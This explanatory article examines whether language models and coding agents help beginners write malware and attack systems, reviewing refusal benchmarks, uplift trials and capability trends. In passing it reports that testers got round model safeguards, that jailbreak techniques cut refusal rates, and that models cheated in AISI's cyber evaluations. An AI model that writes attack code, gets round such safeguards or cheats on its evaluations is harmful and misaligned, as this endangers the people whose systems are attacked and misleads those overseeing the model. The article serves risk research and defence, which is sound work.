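# Malware written with generative AI, and the dispute over teaching students to attack

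## What malware is and what it means to lower the barrier to writing it

Malware is software written to damage a computer, spy on it or take control of it without the owner's consent. Writing it used to require a programmer. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text and code on request, and malicious code is in most respects ordinary code. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, researchers, police forces and AI companies have disagreed about whether LLMs enable attacks by people who could not have carried them out before. A second dispute, older than LLMs, is about teaching students to attack computers. Computer security students learn to defend systems partly by attacking them, and an attacker could use the same lessons, or the same AI tool that helps with the coursework.

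### Kinds of malware

The classic names for malware describe how it spreads. A virus copies itself into other programs or files and often waits for a user to open one. A worm is a complete program that copies itself from machine to machine, usually without anyone's help. A Trojan horse passes for something harmless and does not copy itself. Souppaya and Scarfone (2013) give these definitions in *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but advise organisations not to spend much time on these categories because so much malware mixes several methods.

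Other names describe what the software does after it arrives. A backdoor waits for an attacker's commands, a keystroke logger records what the user types, and a rootkit alters the machine to stay hidden. Souppaya and Scarfone class these as "attacker tools" rather than malware, since none can infect a machine on its own, but in everyday usage they are all called malware. NIST's glossary defines *spyware* as software that secretly gathers information on people or organisations. A related type, the infostealer, supplies stolen passwords to much of the criminal market that Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) describes.

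Ransomware blocks access to a victim's files, usually by encrypting them, and the criminals demand payment to restore them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and National Crime Agency describe it as the most serious organised cybercrime threat to the UK in their white paper *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*. Some groups now steal the data and threaten to publish it instead of encrypting it.

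### The steps of an attack

An attacker has to do a lot besides writing code. The NCSC's *Common cyber attacks* (2016) divides an attack into four stages. In the survey stage, the attacker looks for weaknesses in a target, often using public sources such as social media. In the delivery stage, the attacker gets into a position to use a weakness, for instance by emailing a harmful attachment. In the breach stage, the attacker gains access, and in the last stage, "affect", does whatever the attack was for, such as copying documents or diverting payments.

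A criminal then still has to turn access into money. Few ransomware victims pay, and someone must negotiate with them, run the website used to threaten publication of their files, and launder the cryptocurrency. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) identifies this dull work of administration, customer management and cashing out as a key obstacle to growth for many criminal businesses.

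Some attacks need no malware. Mercer and Watson (2024), in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity*, cite a count by the security company CrowdStrike that found 75% of the intrusions detected in 2023 were malware-free. They attribute the trend partly to attackers who trick people into giving up their logins or who buy access from others. An LLM that wrote flawless malware would not make these attacks easier, and it would remove only one of several obstacles to attacks that do use malware.

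### Who attacks, and with whose tools

Hughes and his co-authors trace how the work came to be divided. In the 1980s and early 1990s, a small number of fairly skilled enthusiasts built their own tools. The web then brought in beginners, whom the underground calls "skids" (from "script kiddies"), who ran other people's tools with little idea of how they worked. Some of them learned the craft that way. Sellers of attack tools found that customers needed a lot of help, and that selling the tool and the help together was more profitable. In this model, called cybercrime as a service, customers rent a capability instead of building it.

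Skilled developers, renters and beginners all still exist, and Europol, the EU's police agency, sorts ransomware groups along roughly the same lines. Members of closed groups write their own malware, host much of their own infrastructure and carry out the attacks themselves. Semi-closed groups recruit partners whose skills they have checked. Public programmes let almost anyone sign up. Their operators supply the malware, and often the negotiating service and leak site too, and take a cut of each ransom. Partners of Qilin, a dominant programme in 2025, keep 80% to 85%. Access to the latest version of another, LockBit, costs about $500.

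The NCSC and NCA point out that a different criminal can carry out each step of a ransomware attack and sell the result to the next. "Initial access brokers", for example, sell ways into organisations. Europol reports that states also buy from this market when they want to cause disruption without being directly involved.

### How low the barrier already was

In 2013, nine years before ChatGPT, Souppaya and Scarfone wrote that easy-to-use toolkits, some of them free, had made it simple for unskilled attackers to produce capable malware to their own specification. The NCSC observed in 2016 that attackers of all abilities tend to try off-the-shelf tools first, and that custom-made tools can become off-the-shelf ones within days of being discovered. In 2023 the UK's security minister wrote in a foreword to the ransomware white paper that people no longer needed advanced knowledge of computing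 to cause havoc. Europol now makes a similar claim about AI.

Each of these statements may well be true, but together they mean that anyone who says in 2026 that the barrier is lower has to say what it is lower than. Hughes and colleagues found that low-skilled members of criminal forums got little out of AI coding tools compared with ready-made scripts, which is roughly what this history suggests.

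Skill is only one barrier, though, and the market has drawbacks of its own. Renters pay fees, and marketplace operators often disappear with their users' money. Buying also leaves traces. Europol finds closed groups harder to identify partly because they buy fewer criminal services, so their names turn up less often in data that police seize or rivals leak. AI might therefore matter even to people who could already rent what they needed, because it could let a small crew write its own tools and avoid suppliers. Europol says AI-powered code assembly and leaked ransomware code already help operators change course quickly.

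### Chatbots and agents

How much an LLM can do for an attacker depends heavily on the software around it. A chatbot only gives answers, and the user has to act on them. Hughes and colleagues write that programmers first used ChatGPT in place of cheat sheets and question-and-answer websites, copying the code and running it themselves. An agent runs commands itself. The model outputs instructions to do things such as read or write a file, and a surrounding program carries them out and returns the results to the model. This repeats until the agent finishes the task or stops without finishing it.

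The difference between a chatbot and an agent is large for a novice, here meaning someone without training or experience in attacking computers. A chatbot user has to know what to ask for, where to run the code it returns and how to interpret error messages. An agent can handle much of this without help. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research institute RAND, concludes that the AI of April 2026 makes attack capabilities far more widely available than the LLMs of 2025 did. Findings about people using chatbots in 2024 or 2025 are therefore weak evidence about people using agents now.

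### Uplift

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better people do at a task with AI than similar people do without it. In the simplest case, it is the difference between the two groups' results.

*uplift = share who succeed with AI − share who succeed without AI*

Suppose researchers give 200 beginners a hacking exercise, 100 with AI and 100 without it. The numbers below are invented.

| What both groups may also use | Succeed without AI | Succeed with AI | Uplift |
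|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 25 percentage points |
| A search engine | 22 of 100 | 32 of 100 | 10 percentage points |
| A search engine and ready-made tools | 40 of 100 | 43 of 100 | 3 percentage points |

We can learn almost nothing about what the AI contributed by looking only at the success rates of beginners who had it, which range from 30% to 43%. The top row measures the AI's contribution for people without a search engine, but every would-be attacker has one. The bottom row comes closest to the choice that a real beginner faces. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval around the ten-point gap in the middle row runs from about −2 to +22 points, so even that result is compatible with no effect.

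For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run uplift trials or were running them. Some trials gave the comparison group basic internet search, while others gave it human experts or different software. One interviewee remarked that uplift is "always relative to something". It is also difficult to stop people in the comparison group from opening a chatbot in another window, and those who do make the measured uplift smaller than the true uplift. An interviewee at an AI company said that complete newcomers to AI may show little uplift because they do not yet know how to use it, and might do much better six months later.

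Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) found in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* that leading organisations define "uplift" in contradictory ways. RAND researchers have used it for any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK government's AI institute has tied it to harmful tasks by bad actors. OpenAI has rarely used the term, and when it has, it has meant an improvement from one model version to the next, which involves no human comparison.

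### Three questions that the debate merges

"AI can write malware" may be an answer to any of three questions, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Researchers test whether a model can produce working malicious code by requesting code and checking whether it does what they asked for. Mercer and Watson list the functions that malware typically needs, including getting installed, staying hidden and receiving commands. They argue that a model able to write code for each function may still be unable to produce a complete working program. In June 2024 they concluded that models could not create sophisticated malware on their own. Newer models have long since overtaken the ones they described, but their distinction between parts and whole still applies to any test that scores fragments of code.

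The uplift question is whether AI helps a person succeed who would otherwise fail. Tests of a model alone cannot settle it, because they leave out the user and what the user could do without the model. The best evidence is a randomised controlled trial, in which chance decides who gets AI. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, ran one with 157 participants of differing skill, half of them with AI tools and half without. Such trials are limited because researchers cannot recruit criminals, so they study students or professionals, whose motives and patience may be quite different.

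Evidence on whether AI increases harm in the world comes from victims, police, criminal forums, recovered malware and prompt logs, which are records on a user's computer of what that person asked an AI tool to do. Nobody can observe how many attacks would have happened without LLMs. The counts are also incomplete. Victims who pay a ransom do not appear on the criminals' leak sites, and the NCSC and NCA say that it is often impossible to attribute an incident to a single actor because so many people are involved.

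Whether a model can write malware, whether it helps beginners, and whether it increases harm are separate questions. A model may write working malware that its user could have downloaded in five minutes. AI may help a beginner a great deal in a trial, but the same beginner may then fail to get past a real company's defences or to collect any money. Harm could also rise without AI helping beginners at all, if skilled crews use it to attack more victims in the same week.

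Mercer and Watson move too quickly between the questions. They note that detections of novel malware had not noticeably risen since GPT-4's release in March 2023, and take this to suggest that systems like it could not create working malware on their own. That conclusion may have been right for 2024, but the observation does little to support it, because detections would also have stayed level if attackers were content with the tools they already had.

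### The teaching question

Offensive security is the skill of attacking computer systems, and much of its use is lawful. Companies hire penetration testers to break in and report what they find. In a larger exercise, a red team attacks a system while a blue team defends it. Students often start with capture the flag (CTF) contests, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find hidden strings of text. Defenders need some of this knowledge even if they never attack anyone. Souppaya and Scarfone tell organisations to build malware skills in their incident response teams and to study how malware behaves, sometimes by running it.

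Such knowledge and tools are dual use, meaning they serve both attackers and defenders. In 2016, the NCSC listed tools designed for penetration testers among the off-the-shelf resources available to criminals. LLMs extend the problem because one system can teach a technique, supply reference material and write code. Mercer and Watson think the models' training data probably includes security courses and red-team materials, so a model that explains an attack to a student may be drawing on texts written for students.

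Universities argued over whether students should write malware well before generative AI. The concept of uplift, meaning the difference between what someone can do with help and without it, applies to a course as much as to a chatbot. A student who means harm can learn elsewhere, such as on the criminal forums Europol describes, which offer newcomers tutorials, recruitment and a social circle. What a course adds for that student has to be weighed against what it adds for classmates who go on to defend hospitals and banks, and who would be unlikely to seek training on a criminal forum. If the teacher also provides an AI agent, what the course adds changes for both kinds of student, though not necessarily equally.

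## Tests that asked language models for malicious code, 2023 to 2026

Researchers have been asking language models for malware since before ChatGPT was widely used, and their results depend heavily on how much of the work the tester did. A 2023 study by Marcus Botacin, a computer scientist at Texas A&M University, is a good example, although it tested OpenAI's GPT-3, which is long out of date.

### GPT-3 could write parts but not programs

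In *GPThreats-3*, Botacin initially hypothesised that GPT-3 would appeal mainly to less skilled attackers, who could use it to learn faster and generate many malware samples automatically. Advanced attackers seemed unlikely to need it. If the model made too many mistakes for beginners to handle, skilled attackers might instead build it into a kit that let beginners choose the behaviours they wanted and used GPT-3 to write the code.

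Botacin first tested whether GPT-3 could handle the library functions used in real malware. These are ready-made routines that programmers call instead of writing their own. About 21,000 malware samples, which a security company had collected from infected machines over eight years, used 11,775 different functions. GPT-3 fully handled roughly 2,700 of them, or 23%. Botacin judged that this might be enough for many common malware tasks.

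Botacin's broad requests for malware failed because GPT-3 tended to write prose about malware instead. When Botacin insisted on code, it returned fragments that each did one small thing and served no malicious purpose. It could reproduce a few famous attacks, probably because examples were common in public code repositories, but not some more recent ones.

Requests for separate components succeeded more often. Botacin chose ten behaviours common in malware and made 100 attempts at each. Code counted as working if it compiled and behaved as expected in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. Between 10% and 90% of attempts worked, depending on the behaviour, and deleting a file was the easiest. Each component took between two and five attempts to work. A script that collected and combined the components produced a complete working program in 67 seconds.

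However, Botacin wrote that script, planned the program's structure and identified in advance the mistakes GPT-3 kept making, so that the script could correct them. This work takes more skill than a beginner has. GPT-3 could join at most five components by itself. The results fit the kit hypothesis much better than the main one, but they show only that a kit was feasible. Botacin did not test whether beginners could use one or would prefer it to the kits already on sale.

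The security company Trend Micro also ran tests in 2023, on GPT-3.5, the easiest version of ChatGPT to use for free. The testers got past the filters OpenAI had by then added against malicious requests, so their results mostly reflect the model's ability. Trend Micro's *A Closer Look at ChatGPT's Role in Automated Malware Creation* reports that every piece of code needed changes, from a corrected file path to rewritten logic, before it would run properly. About 42% of the pieces did what the testers had requested, 10% did part of it and 48% failed. Code for gathering information about a machine succeeded most often (77%) and code for avoiding detection least often (20%).

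ChatGPT also cut long answers short and produced irrelevant code that looked right. It could not supply details that only an attacker can decide, such as which server the malware should connect to. Trend Micro concluded that nobody could yet automate the whole process without substantial human supervision, and that the model was most useful to people who already understood how to make malware. That seems right, since a beginner may not notice when the code is broken.

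### How often models refuse

A model that can write malware may still refuse to, and many tests measured only whether models refuse. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews thirteen public collections of malicious coding requests, released between July 2023 and October 2025. The collections range from 100 to 12,662 requests.

Refusal rates vary widely between tests. Eleven models refused 29% of the requests in RMCBench, a 2024 collection. In MalwareBench, from 2025, 29 models refused 61% of requests, but only 40% after the testers applied known techniques for getting round safeguards. Young and Moody argue against comparing the rates directly because the collections measure different things.

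One reason is that some collections mix requests for working software with questions about how an attack works. In an unpublished test by Young and Moody, thirteen coding models refused nearly all the questions but complied much more often with matching requests for code. The gap between the two refusal rates ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points, depending on the model. In a hypothetical example, a model that refuses 95% of questions and 40% of code requests would have an overall refusal rate of about 90% on a collection that is nine-tenths questions, but about 46% on one that is nine-tenths code requests. In a companion paper, *Code as a Weapon* (2026), Young and Moody sorted 6,675 requests from eight collections and found 4,748 for code and 1,923 for knowledge.

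Scoring is another weak point. None of the thirteen collections included the standard statistic for agreement between independent judges on what counts as a refusal, and many testers relied on automatic scoring. The MalwareBench team checked its main AI judge against human experts on 300 responses. The two agreed about 80% of the time, or 90% on a coarser scale, so a gap of a few points between models doesn't mean much.

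Developers' own tests from 2026 show higher refusal rates. According to *Claude Code*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, that model refused 96.7% of malicious requests when working as a coding agent, compared with 83.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 80.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Only the Sonnet run included a reminder about handling files, so the conditions were not identical. Even Mythos Preview failed to refuse about one request in thirty, and an attacker can repeat a refused request.

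Anthropic found that its later model Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also turned down more legitimate ones. It reports that another model, Mythos 5.1, has refusal rates comparable to those of recent Claude models and still helps with harmless and dual-use security work. All these figures describe commercial models whose developer wants them to refuse. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) argues that people will share open models that have no such guardrails and run them on their own computers. The essay also says these models are just as good as the leading commercial ones, but its argument would hold even if they were somewhat worse, because an attacker with modest aims needs only a model that is good enough.

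### Script Kiddie Uplift

*Script Kiddie Uplift*, a paper by Che, Poveda and colleagues for a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR, combines tests of ability and willingness with a small study of people. The researchers designed eight offensive tasks that a beginner with few resources might realistically attempt. The tasks cover five of the attacker goals in MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used public catalogue of attack methods, and experts confirmed that each step could be completed.

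The team tested ten models from four families, all from around mid-2025, and recorded whether each model refused and whether its code was functionally complete. The models rarely refused, although they recognised the safety concerns in a separate evaluation. Most produced complete code, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini gave the output closest to ready for use. This is a large change from two years earlier, when Trend Micro found that every piece of code needed repair.

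In the human study, 38 novices made 101 attempts at the tasks. Some worked with AI-written code and others with only the internet, and the score was the number of steps completed. Those with the code completed an average of 0.88 more steps (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71) and did better on seven of the eight tasks.

A second analysis, which treated each task as a separate small experiment, was less conclusive. It estimated a 59% chance that a randomly chosen person with the code would outperform a randomly chosen person without it, where 50% would mean no difference. The interval ran from 46% to 72%, so the result is compatible with no effect. Che and colleagues plausibly attribute this to having only eight tasks, but the evidence for a general benefit across beginner tasks is therefore weak.

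The researchers report that weaker participants gained the most. Among people who completed tasks both with and without AI, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of this may be regression to the mean. If the researchers ranked people by their scores without AI, some of the low scorers were just having a bad day and would have improved anyway.

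The comparison group had internet access, so the study comes closer to the choice a beginner actually faces than any test of a model alone. Its main finding is modest, since getting about one step further is not the same as completing an attack. The RAND trial by Aguirre and colleagues, with 157 people, was about four times as large.

### What a successful test establishes

A positive result is much stronger evidence than a negative one. A model that produces working malicious code even once, under conditions others can repeat, has the ability to do so, but a hundred failures may only mean that the tester's prompts were poor. Botacin made more than 20,000 queries and still warned that some answers might appear only after hundreds of attempts at the same request. Refusals are even harder to interpret because they don't show how good the model's code would have been.

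Some tests that ran the code suggest that models often agree to write malicious code but fail to produce code that works, which a refusal rate alone would not show. In JAWS-Bench, a 2025 collection that Young and Moody describe, coding agents accepted 61% of malicious requests on average, but only 27% resulted in code that ran from start to finish. An earlier collection, RedCode, found that more capable models such as GPT-4 wrote more effective harmful software.

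None of these tests can show whether a beginner could have used or profited from the output. The testers were specialists who knew which parts a program needed and could tell working code from code that only looked right, and they ran it in an undefended sandbox. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) makes a similar objection and asks evaluators to consider whether attackers would adopt a tool and what they could achieve with it. In its own tests, leading models often complied but were only moderately accurate on realistic tasks, and it rated the risk from that use as moderate. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, want researchers to measure uplift rather than rely on fixed tests. Malware recovered from real attacks provides another check, because it was not written to pass a test.

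Most of the negative results are out of date for newer models. GPT-3's inability to write a whole program and GPT-3.5's 48% failure rate apply only to those two models. Beginners also no longer have to assemble the parts by hand, since a coding agent can do it. Sperisen and colleagues found that, with an agent, complete beginners could finish within an hour some exercises that had defeated most people using 2025 chatbots. The old refusal rates are also out of date, though Anthropic's newer ones are more reassuring.

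### Whether to publish

Botacin released the code from the GPT-3 study and defended the work by arguing that it is better to know an attack is possible than not to know, and that attackers could discover the method themselves. Researchers in this field often give such reasons. In *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security*, Happe and Cito (2025) examined 16 papers that describe 15 prototypes, mostly systems that use LLMs to carry out attacks in a test environment. Thirteen of the 15 prototypes came with some mention of ethics, but only one paper mentioned an ethics board. Two-thirds gave a specific justification for publishing.

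| Justification | How many gave it |
|---|---|
| Defenders need to prepare | 9 of 15 |
| The prototype is not yet good enough for real attacks | 3 of 15 |
| It continues existing research or existing security tools | 2 |
| Attackers already use LLMs | 2 |
| Defenders or decision-makers need transparency | 2 |

Ten of the 16 papers came with full code. Three others included example prompts, and three included neither, though two of those offered material on request.

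The objection to releasing such work is that attackers can download it as easily as defenders can. Fang and colleagues, whose agents broke into test websites, withheld the detailed steps because they thought a public release would do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues, who built a set of hacking exercises for testing models, released theirs. They argued that other scientists must be able to reproduce the work, and that restrictions may hurt defenders more than criminals, who can buy equivalent tools on black markets. Happe and Cito also favor release, though they wrote three of the 16 papers and so are judging a practice they follow themselves. They regard these systems as general-purpose tools like the ones penetration testers already share, and would withhold only newly found flaws until the software's maker has had a chance to fix them.

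The case for publishing findings is stronger than the case for publishing working tools. Once a hospital's security team knows that a model writes usable malware components, it can act without having the script that assembles them. The argument that publishing helps defenders would also be more convincing if more of the papers helped them. Nine projects cited the need to prepare defenders, but only three gave concrete advice on detecting such attacks or fixing the weaknesses they exploit.

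Saying that a prototype is too weak to matter is a worse argument, because it stops being true as models improve. The software around a model can often run a newer, more capable one without much change, and nobody can recall code that is already public. Happe and Cito also found one paper whose ethics section played down the system's abilities, even though the paper reported complete success in five of ten simulated networks.

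Restricted release is a possible compromise, at least for the test collections. Young and Moody put the requests from *Code as a Weapon* behind an access gate, under terms that forbid using them to train systems that generate malware. They write that none of the thirteen earlier collections they reviewed had such a gate, although their entry for one of them, MOCHA, describes a gated release.

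## The RAND trial of 157 people and the retest with AI agents

*Hacking with AI*, from DFRLab, a research lab at the US think tank Atlantic Council, describes an early study of just four beginners using a language model to attack computers. For a week in June 2023, three people with no coding experience and one with three years of it played online games that teach the basics of breaking into systems. On each level they used either ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, or Google and other websites. The researchers recorded how long each level took and how difficult participants found it.

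ChatGPT was good at small, well-defined jobs, such as supplying a command to search for a file, and participants found this much faster than looking the command up. They found it less useful for open-ended problems, and it refused more requests as the levels came to resemble real hacking. Some of its wrong answers were also convincing. In a task that involved recovering scrambled text, it got 25 of the 30 characters right, including those at the beginning and end, so the mistake was easy to miss. One participant lost more than an hour to a wrong answer of this kind and called ChatGPT's approachability "kind of a false comfort". The participant said that with conflicting search results, you at least learn not to trust what you find.

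Four people are far too few to estimate uplift, but the experiment suggests why a beginner might fail to complete an attack even when a model helps with most of the steps. The steps depend on each other, so one wrong answer that the beginner can't spot is enough to spoil every later step.

### How RAND set up its trial

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, commissioned RAND to run a much larger study of people below expert level. Aguirre and colleagues carried it out between September 2025 and January 2026 and published it on 28 May 2026. They sorted participants into tiers by skill and compared novices with "technical participants", some of whom had a background in cybersecurity.

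About half of the 157 participants were randomly chosen to get AI. Keen or talented people were therefore about as likely to have it as not, so the AI is the most likely cause of any difference too large to be luck. The participants with AI used chatbot versions of models available by August 2025: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

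Participants had eight hours for capture-the-flag exercises in network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Each exercise was an attack chain, a series of questions that led through an attack from start to finish. Completing a chain is a demanding standard, since someone who solves every step but the last still counts as having failed. The workshop study by Che and colleagues used a less demanding one, scoring novices on the number of steps they completed.

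### What people managed with chatbots

Nearly all participants failed to complete the harder chains, with or without AI. AI was therefore not enough to get them to the end, but with completion rates near zero in both groups, the trial can't show whether it brought them any closer.

On the easiest chain, novices with AI had a completion rate 18 percentage points higher than novices without it. Among technical participants, the gap was 5 points. But across the chains and skill tiers, the gaps were generally not statistically significant, meaning that chance alone could plausibly have produced them.

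A gap of 18 points sounds too big to be luck, but it can easily be insignificant in a trial of this size. Splitting 157 people by skill and then by access to AI leaves only about 40 in each group, if there are two tiers of equal size. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 38% of 40 novices with AI finish the chain (about 15 people), compared with 20% of 40 novices without it (8 people). The standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary if the researchers repeated the trial with different people, is

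*√(0.38 × 0.62 / 40 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 40) ≈ 0.099, or 9.9 percentage points*

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 19.5 points, on either side of the gap, so it runs from −1.5 to +37.5 points. Because it includes zero, the result is not statistically significant, though it comes close.

The same interval includes both no effect and a near tripling of a novice's chance of success, so the trial can't distinguish between them. If the true uplift were 18 points, a trial with 40 people per group would miss it slightly more than half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 96 people per group. The RAND trial therefore doesn't prove that the chatbots of 2025 gave novices no help.

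It is even harder to show that novices gained more than technical participants. Novices gained 18 points and technical participants 5, and the 13-point difference carries the uncertainty of both figures. If the technical groups also had 40 people each, and 60% finished with AI against 55% without, the interval around the difference would run from about −16 to +42. Aguirre and colleagues describe the evidence for higher uplift among novices as limited. They say it may fit the "skill-levelling" seen in other studies, where AI helps weaker performers most. However, IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in a hacking competition.

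A trial in another field had a similar result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* tested 153 novices on laboratory work in the summer of 2025. The whole workflow was completed by 5.2% of those with AI (about four people) and 6.6% of those with only the internet (about five). The participants with AI seemed somewhat more likely to get through intermediate steps. The agreement between the trials makes it less likely that RAND's result was a quirk of its exercises, but both trials were weakened by including some tasks so difficult that hardly anyone finished them, with or without help.

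### First steps, speed and refusals

AI helped RAND's novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave people some combination of basic skills and motivation to carry on, rather than helping equally on every task. That is plausible, but at least part of the pattern could also arise if most novices got stuck early, because too few would have reached the later questions to show much difference there.

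If the onboarding account is right, the trial may be a poor guide to committed criminals, who don't need a chatbot to keep them interested. It would be more relevant to people who are curious about hacking but would otherwise give up quickly. Aguirre and colleagues accordingly advise AI developers to avoid enabling new would-be attackers, and companies to patch known weaknesses and expect more persistent attackers.

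Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. These differences were not significant either, and they are hard to interpret because they cover only people who finished. Randomisation made the AI and non-AI groups comparable at the start, but the people who finished may differ between them. If AI helped some weaker novices finish, their slow times would make the speed-up look smaller than it was.

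Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer at some point, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the uplift from models with safeguards, and the same models without safeguards might have helped more. It is unclear how much more, because Aguirre and colleagues report only that refusals made participants less efficient, not that they stopped anyone.

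### The retest with an agent

Four of the trial's ten authors then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, using the company's publicly available Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. Sperisen and colleagues published the results on 25 June 2026.

| | Trial | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Who worked on the challenges | 157 people, half of them with chatbots | An agent, with simple prompts from the researchers |
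| AI models | Five models available by August 2025 | Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 |
| Time | Eight hours allowed | Under an hour per challenge |
| Harder chains | Almost nobody finished | Solved |
| Comparison group without AI | Yes | No |

Using the models for all the challenges cost less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the researchers intervened only minimally, to deal with processes that had hung.

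No novices took part in the retest, so it measured what an agent can do, and any figure for uplift drawn from it is a guess. If novices could run Claude Code as well as the researchers did, uplift on the harder chains would be close to 100 percentage points, because almost nobody finished those chains in the trial. Real novices would probably do worse, since some would struggle to install the program and others would meet refusals or give up when it stalled. RAND's researchers also had the advantage of knowing that every challenge had a solution. But these problems are much smaller than the ones that defeated people in the trial, and a chatbot can help with the installation. A repeat of the trial with agents would likely find significant uplift on the same chains.

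The time and cost figures are slightly less reliable because at least one run did not start from scratch. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time and money by using progress that another model had already made on a target. They treat this as a warning about real attacks, since an agent could similarly benefit from an earlier break-in if the company had only partly repaired the damage.

The retest changed both the models and the software around them, so it can't show which mattered more. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, only about six months after the newest models in the trial. Software alone can make a large difference. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that in late 2024 the best software for running models as agents raised the average success rate on a set of programming tasks by almost 40%. A useful experiment that is still missing would be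 to give novices the trial's own 2025 models as agents.

Sperisen and colleagues describe AI as of April 2026, a month before RAND published the trial. So when RAND reported that people with chatbots generally showed no significant uplift, the public already had access to much more capable AI. Safeguards on commercial agents could not contain that capability for long. In July 2026, AISI reported that a model anyone can download performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow cyber tasks. On longer simulated attacks, it was closer to the older Opus 4.5. Overall, it was four to seven months behind the leading models.

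### How quickly trials go out of date

AISI uses a measure called the cyber time horizon to track what models can do without human help. It is the length of task that a model can complete with a given chance of success, measured by the time a human expert would need. The tasks involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in self-contained systems. AISI timed experts on more than a third of them and used experts' estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an 80% chance of completing tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

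If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then over *t* months it grows by a factor of

*2^(t/d)*

AISI's December 2025 report estimated that the length of cyber task AI models had a 50% chance of completing was doubling roughly every eight months. It had risen from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, reports that by February AISI had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. That change raises the implied growth from about 2.8 times a year to about 5.9 times. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then performed well above both trends.

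Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, ran its own tests with ten security professionals and estimated that AI's offensive cyber capabilities have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus put the success rate of Opus 4.6, one of the models in RAND's retest, at 50% on tasks of roughly three hours.

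The latest figures depend heavily on how much computing AISI lets a model use, measured in tokens, the chunks of text a model reads and writes. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, the leading models' horizon at 80% reliability was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the previous year was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget, which implies a doubling time more than a third shorter.

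The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, because as of May the longest task in the collection took an expert 12 hours and only six tasks took eight hours or more. AISI also reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so some successes may not reflect real skill.

Time horizons matter a great deal to novices, although, like the retest, they don't measure uplift. Unlike experts, novices usually can't rescue an agent that gets stuck halfway through an attack, so they gain more each time agents become able to finish longer tasks alone.

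The horizons also show how quickly a trial becomes outdated. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it would roughly quadruple in the about nine months between the release of the newest models in RAND's trial and the trial's publication. Aguirre and colleagues want regulators to make developers report how much uplift their models provide. A developer that relied on trials this slow would often be reporting on models it had already replaced.

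### Targets without defenders

Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". Neither the trial nor the retest tested this claim about real computers, because nobody was defending the targets.

In an exercise without defenders, an agent can try dozens of approaches, most of them clumsy, until one works, because failed attempts have almost no consequences. On a defended network, any of those attempts might set off an alarm. Suppose each action carries a 2% chance that a defender notices it and shuts the attacker out. An attack of 10 actions would then go unnoticed 82% of the time, but an attack of 100 actions only 13% of the time (0.98 to the power of 100). An agent that always succeeds against a passive target could fail most of the time against a defended one. Sperisen and colleagues call for evaluations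 with defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They add that AI may also be helping defenders, which attack-only exercises don't measure.

Real defenders vary widely in quality. In August 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the results of a test in which its human red team attacked a government services body and a water company at the same time, using the same plan. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) reports that staff at one organisation caught the first malicious program and took the affected machines offline in between 2 and 20 minutes. Nobody at the other organisation responded, and the red team read the security staff's email to check whether anyone had noticed. An exercise without defenders is fairly realistic for an organisation like the second one.

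Even with the quick response, the red team took over the main Windows network and reached the most sensitive systems at both organisations. But its members were skilled professionals who could change their approach after losing a machine, and a novice with an agent might not recover so well.

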